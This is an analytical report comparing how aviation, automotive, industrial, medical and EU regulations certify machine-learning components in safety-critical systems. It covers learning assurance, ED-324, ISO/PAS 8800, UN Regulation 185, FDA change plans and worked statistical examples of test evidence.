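Three standards matter most. ARP4754 covers the development of whole aircraft systems, including how engineers divide requirements among a system's parts. ARP4761 covers the safety assessment, in which engineers list the ways a function could fail and grade each one as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. DO-178C covers software. The grade normally determines the software's assurance level: A if a failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor.

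Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace, explain that all three standards assume engineers can specify a system's behaviour explicitly, trace it and verify it with repeatable tests. Under ARP4754, engineers divide requirements until each piece is small enough to build, but they cannot divide "detect other aircraft" any further once they assign it to a neural network. They therefore have no detailed requirements to trace the network's weights to under DO-178C. They can still list hazards under ARP4761, but a network is software with a measured error rate, and aviation sets numerical failure targets only for hardware.

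Structural coverage also provides little evidence that a learned component works. DO-178C requires tests at level C to run every statement in the program, and levels B and A have stricter coverage requirements. But a neural network's program is mostly one loop that multiplies and adds, and it calculates every neuron for every input, even those that output zero. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test can therefore give 100% coverage. For example, testing a network on one picture of an empty sky can give full coverage without showing that the network can detect an aircraft.

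The industry described these problems itself. SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish aviation standards in the United States and Europe, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's "statement of concerns", *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021; SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022), compares the existing standards with the way developers build learned components. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. It was worried about gaps in training data, unintended behaviour that ordinary tests are unlikely to expose, and outputs that neither designers nor pilots can interpret. It was also concerned about integration, because a network's performance is expressed as a set of probabilities, while the conventional systems around it are designed for definite behaviour.

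### Learning assurance and the W

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which means showing that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected" and that the network performs well enough on new inputs. The idea grew out of two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft. Cima and colleagues report on the second. Their process adds another V to the usual one, which makes a W. For a camera system that detects other aircraft, it would go roughly like this:

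1. Engineers write requirements for the system and then for the network, for example that it must detect a small aeroplane 3 km away in daylight.
2. They collect and label images that cover the required conditions, and divide them into sets for training, validation and final testing.
3. They choose the network's design and the measures of success, and train it.
4. They test the one network they have selected on the images held back for that purpose, and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
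5. They convert the network to run on the flight computer.
6. They measure the converted network's accuracy, running time and memory use on that computer.
7. They check independently that the team used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.
8. They test the whole system against its original requirements.

Training and conversion are the two low points of the W. The fourth step replaces the tracing that a network makes impossible. Instead of linking each requirement to a line of code, the engineers try to bound the network's error on images it has never seen:

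$$\text{average error in use} \;\le\; \text{error on the test data} + \varepsilon.$$

EASA wants applicants to quantify $\varepsilon$. For $n$ independent test images and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives $\varepsilon \approx 1.22/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 images, $\varepsilon$ is 1.2 percentage points, so a network that gets 3% of them wrong should get at most 4.2% wrong in use. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ to one in 10,000 would take about 150 million images, although the $3/p$ rule needs only 30,000 if the network makes no errors on them. The bound also assumes that the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will record in service, and it limits only the average error rate. Cima and colleagues warn that a good average can hide weak performance in part of the operating range.

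The fifth step needs its own evidence. EASA's objective LM-06 requires developers to document every change they make to move the network to flight hardware, and to demonstrate that none degrades its behaviour. Comparing two accuracy scores would be a poor demonstration. A network could score 95% before and after conversion but make new errors on 2% of the images, offset by corrections on another 2%. If the new errors were mostly on distant aircraft against dark ground, the converted network would be more dangerous despite having the same score. A convincing comparison has to cover results for each image, or at least for each condition.

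EASA prefers evidence about the finished network to evidence about the software that trained it. Developers who want credit for a reliable training process have to qualify the training tools as well, under a separate objective.

For now, EASA accepts only networks that developers train offline from labelled examples, and it excludes assurance levels A and B. A developer also may not claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system. The reasons are limited operating experience and the lack of accepted methods. The FAA's general guidance on system safety allows a major failure condition about once in 100,000 flight hours and a hazardous one about once in ten million. By the $3/p$ rule, testers could support the first figure with 300,000 hours without a failure, which a large development programme might manage, but the second would take 30 million. Regulators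 don't set such targets for software, so EASA doesn't give this argument, but it suggests that the line between B and C is sensible.

### The European rules so far

EASA began handling real applications before it had rules for learned components. After applicants proposed to build neural networks into their systems, it wrote *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). This is a special condition, an extra requirement for designs that the ordinary rules do not cover adequately. It is only a few lines long. The applicant must meet every applicable objective in one chapter of EASA's guidance, known as the concept paper, so that guidance becomes mandatory for the project.

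EASA proposed general rules later, publishing NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, partly because the EU's AI Act requires it. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the proposal covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work in a team with them. These levels describe how much authority the AI has and are separate from the assurance levels A to D. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be, and that a certified system may not keep learning in service. Developers can retrain it offline and release the result as a controlled change.

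Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, such as aerodromes. Until then, the framework has no direct link to the existing rules for aircraft, crews or air traffic control.

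The guidance has moved ahead of the rules. In June EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3 (advanced automation), where the human may be far away or absent. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 or the lower half of Level 3 before 2035.

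The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to the timing and also wants people to remain the sole decision-makers. It warns against any framework that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. That position is hard to reconcile with Level 2, which EASA defines as including automatic decisions and actions under human oversight.

EASA expected its first approvals before now. Its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that the framework would allow the agency to certify a Level 1 system in 2025, Dubois (2024) reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway-overrun warnings as a likely first and traffic detection as the next. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected formal approvals by the end of the year. But when EASA (2026) summarised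 its work for Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, it described AI assistance for aircrew as something the industry was exploring, and listed proposals, guidance and research but no approved system. A policy paper might not mention every approval, but EASA would have had good reason to mention its first.

### The Collins cruise-level network

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA tells companies to use the existing process wherever it works and to begin with functions that can do little harm. Where a design raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, which records how that applicant will show compliance. Like EASA, the FAA will at first consider only networks that stay fixed once in service.

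Collins Aerospace offered a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude to a pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say the company chose the function as a low-criticality trial. The function only gives advice and the pilot always makes the decision, so it was graded level D. A poor recommendation would probably waste some fuel.

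Collins first sent the FAA a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

- The design of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain.
- The training data, including how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, with its tools and settings.
- Test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function.

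The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting this out. The paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment. The FAA did not relax the assurance requirements, even though the network was only one part of a larger piece of software.

The issue paper records an agreement about evidence, but equipment containing the network still needs its own approval, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report no such approval. Their case therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that developers can certify learned components under existing processes.

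The network was also about as easy to approve as a learned component can be. The description suggests that it learned to reproduce the conventional algorithm's answers. If so, engineers could calculate the right answer for any flight and generate as many examples as they wanted. Its inputs are presumably a small set of numbers such as weight, altitude and temperature, so engineers could check the whole range systematically. A network that processes camera images has neither advantage. DO-178C also does not require structural coverage at level D, so nobody had to decide what should replace it. The Collins agreement is a useful precedent for other small networks that replace a slow calculation, but it offers little guidance for approving perception networks.

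*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify harder applications, such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

### ED-324, the joint standard

The committee behind the statement of concerns is writing a standard that both regulators could accept, as they both accept DO-178C. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, sets out the scope of the first issue. The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but not human factors or information security. Like EASA's policy, it is limited to offline learning from labelled examples and to assurance level C or below. The committee has not agreed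 on guidance for levels A and B.

The standard introduces a unit called the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. Engineers develop and verify this unit through a W-shaped process much like EASA's, then implement it in hardware and software under the existing standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers must check that the installed network still matches the trained one after they integrate the hardware and software, because they cannot check this by testing the pieces separately.

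The presentation is less convincing on how a network fails. It states that a deployed model is software and is therefore either correct or incorrect, but also that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These claims are consistent only if "correct" means that the network makes an acceptable number of mistakes. The presentation also treats graphics processors and sensors as hardware that fails at random. A flipped bit is a random failure, but a network that runs seven times slower because it shares a chip with other programs has a design problem, which a random failure rate does not describe.

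Publication has been delayed at least twice. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. By August the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the committee next meets on 7 December. The paper of worked use cases has moved from the second quarter of 2026 to 30 June 2027, so the first applicants may have to use the standard for six months without examples. A paper on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning and a volume of supporting information are due the same day.

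### Standards first or applications first

The strongest practical argument for writing standards first is that data are hard to repair afterwards. Developers who know the objectives from the start can record where each image came from and keep the test images separate, rather than risk having to collect everything again during certification. A shared standard also lets two regulators accept the same evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without one, companies would have to certify their products twice, at a cost that would probably rule out machine learning altogether. Although they work for three manufacturers and so have an interest in a single process, the duplication they describe is a real problem.

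The case against such a standard is that the people writing it have few finished projects to learn from. They may demand evidence that nobody can produce, or leave out evidence that matters. ED-324's missed dates suggest how hard it is to agree on requirements without a specific project to consider. The FAA's method avoids this by starting with functions where a mistake does little damage and finding out what evidence an applicant can supply. But the agreements apply to particular projects, and the easiest projects come first. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both regulators to publish more detailed papers on common uses, so that other companies know what to expect.

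In practice the two regulators are closer than these labels suggest. EASA has applied its guidance to individual projects since 2022, and the FAA supports common standards in its roadmap and sits on the ED-324 committee. They differ more in their doubts about the draft. EASA's main worry is that the draft will arrive too late to support the European rules. The FAA objects that it focuses on the development process instead of the network installed on the aircraft. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six properties of that network and show that it meets them: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, statistical confidence in the outputs, sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the permitted inputs.

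The FAA's objection seems right for learned components. A careful process is good evidence about hand-written code because it documents a reason for every line, but an equally careful process can produce a network with a serious weakness that no record explains. Testing the finished network is also limited, because the number of trials needed grows as the permitted failure rate falls. Process evidence and test results together may be enough at levels C and D. At levels A and B, testing would take too long and process evidence would be too weak to replace it, which may be why neither side has a proposal for those levels.

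### Beyond the edge of the network

These documents cover the network thoroughly but give much less detail about the components around it. All six of the FAA's properties describe the network alone. ED-324 leaves the system-level standards unchanged, on the view that engineers can treat a finished machine learning constituent like any other part. This works if the constituent's requirements include everything the next component relies on. A requirement to detect 95% of aircraft within 3 km, for example, would leave out some of what that component needs.

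Cima and colleagues examine Daedalean's traffic detector, in which a network looks for aircraft in single images and a conventional tracker joins the detections into paths and fills in gaps. The designers had the network process each image separately so that ordinary software would handle as much of the problem as possible. They treat the network as a noisy sensor, which lets them state what the tracker needs from it. The network's errors must average zero, have a known spread, and be uncorrelated from one image to the next.

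Learning assurance promises none of these. It limits the average size of the errors, but a network can have small errors that all point the same way. The errors may also persist from one image to the next, as in Pai's taxiway example. If each estimate of an aircraft's position in the image has a typical error of $\sigma$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ estimates has a typical error of

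$$\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,\rho}{n}}.$$

With $\sigma = 5$ pixels and ten images, the standard deviation of the average is 1.6 pixels if the errors are independent and 3.7 pixels if $\rho$ is 0.5. A tracker that assumes independence will report 1.6 in both cases, so it understates its uncertainty when the errors are correlated. If its position estimate is wrong, it may then reject a later, correct detection as an outlier, even though both components meet their own specifications.

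Daedalean's engineers found that their network identified a traffic cone as a helicopter, apparently because it had trained on a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped part. A tracker removes brief errors, but a cone looks like a cone in every image, so this error would persist and the tracker would probably confirm the cone as traffic. Cima and colleagues recommend testing the average error in separate parts of the operating range, and checking that the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Modern networks often fail the second check, which matters because a tracker may use the stated confidence to weight each detection.

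Their hazard assessment also shows that the seriousness of an error depends on what surrounds the network:

| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lost, system reports it, no traffic nearby | Minor | Minor |
| Detection lost, system reports it, traffic on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| Detection lost without warning, no traffic nearby | Major | Hazardous |
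| Detection lost without warning, traffic on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Misleading detection without warning | Major, or hazardous with a threat | Catastrophic |

Under the usual conversion, the hazardous entries in the middle column require assurance level B, which EASA excludes for now. This would rule out the pilot's version unless its designers could justify a lower level for the network through the design of the rest of the system. Cima and colleagues argue that adding a monitor would not be enough, because the network, tracker and monitor together need a high assurance level. They also note that EASA does not accept the 2017 edition of ASTM's runtime assurance practice as a means of compliance.

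Even the milder grades for the pilot's version depend on the assumption that the crew will stay as alert for other traffic after the system is installed as they were before. The operator's complacency in Tempe is a reason to doubt that assumption, and an unannounced failure is more dangerous if pilots look outside less.

EASA and Daedalean kept the most useful parts of this analysis confidential, including the detailed treatment of the tracker, the integration of the full system, the fault tree and the assignment of assurance levels. Another developer can learn from the public version which failures would be hazardous, but not how the design keeps them rare enough.

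## What do the standards for cars, machines and medical devices require, and what do they leave out?

Aviation regulators usually join a project early, whereas the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates American cars, more often gets involved near the end of development, according to the National Academies. Developers therefore produce much of the evidence about a car's learned components under industry standards before any official sees it. Factory machines and medical devices have their own regulators and standards, and the European Union has added an AI law that spans these sectors.

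### One brake and three road standards

Suppose a car has an automatic emergency brake. A camera network looks for pedestrians, a program decides whether to brake, and a controller operates the brakes. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) each cover different things that can go wrong.

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a flipped bit or a programming error that makes the car brake hard with nothing ahead. Engineers grade each hazard by severity (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (E1 to E4), and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (C1 to C3). They add the three class numbers to get the grade. A total of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Braking hard in front of a lorry that is following closely could kill someone (S3), and the lorry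 driver can do little about it (C3). If cars are often in that position (E4), the hazard is ASIL D. The target is then for random hardware failures to cause less than one such event per 100 million hours.

Engineers also set a time limit for dealing with each fault. At 6 m/s², a false braking command that lasts 0.2 s slows the car by only 1.2 m/s, or about 4 km/h. If tests show that braking this briefly is harmless but braking any longer is not, the system has 0.2 s to detect the fault and cancel the command.

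ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. If the network does not recognise a person pushing a bicycle in the dark, the camera, computer and code may all be working as designed, so there is no fault for ISO 26262 to cover. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such errors, then change the sensors, the software or the conditions in which the brake may operate. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, so they also have to choose one and do enough testing to support it. If they accept one needless emergency stop per 10,000 hours, by the $3/p$ rule they need 30,000 hours of testing without one.

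The newest of the three, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with the reasons a learned component goes wrong. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies, but leaves the hazard analysis to those two standards. For the brake, engineers would ask whether the training data contained too few night scenes, write requirements for better data, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to some AI that ISO 21448 does not cover, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO 21448 excludes such a controller because it does not need to understand the traffic around it.

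| What goes wrong with the brake | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| A flipped bit commands full braking | ISO 26262 |
| The network runs late because another program is using its chip | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera | ISO 21448 |
| The network misses pedestrians at night because it trained on few night scenes | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Conversion to 8-bit numbers makes the network miss distant pedestrians | Arguably all three |
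| The tracking program discards a pedestrian's past positions when her label changes | ISO 21448, if somebody thinks of it |

If a company gives each document to a separate team, the items in the last two rows could easily go unchecked.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires each project to construct its own argument for safety, and sets no error rate that a network has to achieve. ISO explains that uses of AI vary so widely, and the technology changes so quickly, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements". The document is a "publicly available specification", which is less formal than a full standard, and ISO now lists it as due for revision. In March, the committee abandoned the proposal for a second part with general requirements, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), so that part will not appear soon.

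### Safety cases and UL 4600

ISO leaves each project to make its own safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, first published by the American safety organisation UL in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It lists many topics that the safety case has to address, including sensors, machine learning, timing and maintenance, but it does not specify how to build the vehicle or how many miles to test it. An independent assessor has to examine the safety case. Developers also have to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that would show, once the vehicle is in use, that part of the argument is wrong.

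A short case for the emergency brake might claim that on dry city streets, at up to 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car fails to stop for a pedestrian in at most one encounter in 10,000. The claim rests on four smaller ones:

| Claim | Permitted failures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network reports the pedestrian at least 25 m away | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 varied encounters without a miss |
| Braking starts within 0.3 s of the image | 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 timed runs on the car's own computer, none of them late |
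| The brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² | 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 recorded stops on dry roads, none of them weaker |
| If the first three claims hold, the car stops in time | None | Proof |

The proof is simple arithmetic. The car travels 4.2 m in 0.3 s and needs another 16.1 m to stop, for a total of 20.3 m, which is less than 25 m. The permitted failures add up to one in 10,000, as claimed.

An assessor could object that each of the three test results holds with 95% confidence, so all three together are only guaranteed to hold with 85%. Raising that to 95% would take over a third more trials of each kind. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the car needs 28 m to stop and hits the pedestrian, so the case depends on restricting the system to dry roads or detecting rain. The 60,000 encounters may also include long runs of nearly identical scenes. An assessor can raise all these objections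 without knowing how the network works inside, which is much of the appeal of a safety case.

The table also shows which evidence a software update invalidates. If the developer retrains the network, the first row needs new evidence, and so does the second row if the new network is larger. The brake tests and the proof remain valid.

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them already believe the conclusion. A British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. It also found that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined work on it. Independent assessment helps only if the assessor has the time, knowledge and authority to reject a safety case.

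### The UN rules on automated driving

Safety cases are now entering the law. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted two rules for automated driving systems with nearly the same content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they differ in legal force. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty and binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU. Those countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and is a template that each country may choose to adopt.

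Regulation 185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect sooner, about a month after its article *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

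Both rules cover systems that do all the driving within stated conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over. A manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible test environments, and a mix of simulated, track and road tests. After the vehicles go on sale, it must monitor them and report serious events. The record of a March meeting in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a May proposal for the annexes that did include a few numbers, such as a deceleration of 4 m/s² for certain fallbacks and video from 7 s before to 7 s after an event.

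The central requirement is that the system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats this as a general concept. It would let manufacturers choose how to apply the concept, provided they explain their choice, without ranking the methods. This would give manufacturers wide discretion over the comparison they use. Waymo's published crash figures compare its cars with all drivers on the road, including drunk ones. A company that compared its cars only with sober, attentive drivers would face a harder test of the same requirement.

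Governments began finding gaps within months. In papers from October 2026 that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the United Kingdom identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, and the reverse. In another paper, it suggests examining how a car should perform when expected remote help does not arrive. Japan has proposed reviewing end-to-end driving models, because investigators may be unable to trace the cause of an accident or reproduce it. It has not yet proposed specific requirements. The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, has until January 2029 to submit its final drafts.

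China is moving faster. GlobalAutoRegs reports that its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721, came out on the same day as the UN's notice and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. A Chinese delegate said the national rules are based on the UN template but have more detailed provisions. The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving. In July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and work zones. Comments close a year later.

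### Industrial controls and machines

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels 1 to 4. For a safety function in frequent use, level 2 allows at most one dangerous random hardware failure per million hours, and each higher level allows a tenth as many as the level below it.

Suppose a robot arm has to slow down when a camera network detects a person nearby. If someone approaches ten times an hour and the network misses one person in 10,000, the arm fails to slow down once in 1,000 hours on average. That rate is 1,000 times the level 2 limit. But, as in aviation, the numerical limit applies only to hardware. For software errors, IEC 61508 recommends lists of development techniques, most of which are meant for code written by people. The robot's electronics could therefore meet the limit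 comfortably even though its network does not.

When software changes, IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis, which determines whether engineers recheck the changed module, the modules it affects, or the whole system. This saves a lot of work when someone corrects ten lines of code. But after a neural network is retrained, the changed module is the entire network, and everything that uses its outputs may be affected.

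*ISO/IEC TR 5469*, published in early 2024, addresses the use of AI in functional safety. A draft quoted in *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) covers the properties, risk factors and methods involved in using AI inside a safety function. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. A small neural network that reproduces a known formula might qualify for class I, and one that interprets camera images would at best be in class II. It would be hard to place a vision-language-action model anywhere but class III.

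The technical report can describe methods but cannot require them. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements and validation methods for AI in safety functions across industries. The National Academies expect it to become a foundation for the safety standards for factories, machines and cars. They described it as a draft at the end of 2024, when the joint working group developing it had existed for about a year.

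The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess any safety component whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. A machine with such behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, keep records of its safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct it at any time. The limit on movement is the easiest of these requirements to check, because a conventional monitor can stop an arm that crosses a boundary, regardless of the network's output. The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a robot that keeps learning at work, but manufacturers disagree about whether it covers a network that a developer trained once and then froze.

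### Medical devices and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than other regulators on updates. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device has to apply again. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

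A plan's three parts describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks, including their effects on the rest of the device. The changes can't alter the device's intended use. For an insulin pump with a network that predicts low blood sugar, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the network twice a year on data from new patients. The manufacturer could release a new version only if it predicted at least 95% of low-sugar episodes and was no more than one percentage point worse than the old version in any age group.

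Here the regulator knows the test and the pass mark before the new network exists, which is rare in the other sectors. But the pass mark is only useful if the test includes enough episodes. With 1,000 independent episodes, a measured rate of 95% is uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the test cannot reliably detect a drop of one point. Narrowing the uncertainty to half a point takes about 7,300 episodes, and the plan would need that many in every age group.

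Using the same test repeatedly weakens it too. Suppose a company trains 20 candidate networks, none of them good enough, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

The Netherlands has proposed a looser scheme for cars, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. Authorities would audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, and would not have to approve each new model again. The proposal avoids AI tests for particular products, whereas an FDA plan includes such a test. Authorities would learn from the audit that the company tests its updates, but not what result it considers good enough.

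The medical approach also depends on the doctor. The National Academies say that AI for medical images is common partly because it advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. Developers of most safety-critical systems have to show, before use, that the system is safe without relying on a person. In this respect, an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose is more like a car than like software that advises a doctor on X-rays.

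### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product whose regulations require an outside assessment. The developer must then manage risks, control data quality, keep records, and allow for human oversight. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, but the Act does not supply the thresholds. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, an approach similar to the FDA's plan.

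As adopted, the Act applied these duties directly to machinery and medical devices but not to cars and aircraft. For those, the European Commission must take the same requirements into account when it writes rules under existing vehicle and aviation laws. The duties were originally due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force.

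Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detailed methods. A company that follows one is legally presumed to have met the corresponding part of the Act. The committee responsible, CEN/CENELEC JTC 21, covers subjects such as risk management and conformity assessment, according to the National Academies. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, did so that October. The delay was one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the duties.

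### Six kinds of evidence compared

The table below compares these documents and aviation's software standard on six kinds of evidence about a system with learned components. "Measurable" means the document requires a number, even if the developer chooses it. "Mentioned" means it refers to the subject or calls for evidence without defining what result is good enough. "Left to the case" means it has no specific rule and relies on the developer's safety argument to cover the subject. "Silent" means it has no specific provision.

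| Document | End-to-end timing | Deployed hardware | Model mismatch | Several learned components | Combining unlike evidence | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Measurable, for faults | Measurable | Mentioned | Silent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| ISO 21448 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Silent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Left to the case | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
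| UL 4600 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Left to the case | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| UN Regulation 185 | Left to the case | Left to the case | Mentioned | Left to the case | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| IEC 61508 | Measurable | Measurable | Mentioned | Silent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Silent | Mentioned | Silent | Silent | Silent | Mentioned |
| FDA change plans | Silent | Mentioned | Silent | Mentioned | Silent | Measurable |
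| EU AI Act | Silent | Mentioned | Silent | Mentioned | Silent | Mentioned |
| DO-178C (aviation) | Measurable, per program | Mentioned | Mentioned | Silent | Silent | Mentioned |

The table omits TR 5469 because that report contains no requirements. It also omits TS 22440 and aviation's ED-324 because the available descriptions are of drafts.

Nearly all the measurable entries come from standards that predate learned components. ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 have numbers for timing and hardware because engineers have known for decades how to measure response times and count failed chips. Those numbers are still useful for systems with a network, since timing limits apply whether a command comes from a network or from conventional code. But they don't measure whether the network on the car's chip gives the same outputs as the one its developers tested.

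No document sets a measurable criterion for model mismatch. A forthcoming ISO standard covers virtual test environments, but its scope excludes the validation of individual models of sensors or vehicle dynamics, where many of the errors arise. UN delegates are also discussing when simulation may replace physical tests in vehicle regulations more widely. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the questions they have not settled include credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins.

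The column on several learned components is the emptiest. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on integrating and verifying an AI system, and the AI Act calls for developers to describe how a system interacts with other AI systems. Neither gives a test that would detect when a tracking program treats a network's errors as independent although they persist over time. Many documents call for different kinds of evidence to support one conclusion, and ISO/PAS 8800 discusses the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. But none has a rule for combining a proof about a controller, a 95% limit on a camera's error and a million miles of driving into one failure rate.

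### Should the standards contain more numbers?

One argument for setting numerical criteria now is that, without them, two manufacturers can satisfy Regulation 185 with different ideas of a careful driver, different tests and different levels of confidence. Authorities then have no common scale for comparing them, and a company under pressure to launch can choose a criterion its system already meets. Numerical criteria can also be limited to what engineers can already test. For example, a rule could require the delay from camera to brake to stay below the figure in the safety case on 99.99% of images, measured on the production computer.

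The argument for waiting to set numerical thresholds is that a bad threshold can be worse than none. Researchers introduced neuron coverage in 2017. If a committee had made 90% coverage compulsory the following year, companies would have spent money reaching it, perhaps with little benefit to safety. Correcting the rule could have taken years, because standards are revised slowly. The current edition of IEC 61508, for example, dates from 2010. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) likewise treats the new UN rules as the beginning of a framework that needs refinement as the technology matures.

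A safety measure can also score well in tests and still make a poor pass mark. The European Commission tested possible safety indicators on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This means a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. The measure is useful for monitoring a fleet. If it were used as a pass mark, though, most of the driving it flagged would be harmless, because crashes are so rare, and a car that kept its distance from other vehicles could pass even if it failed to detect pedestrians.

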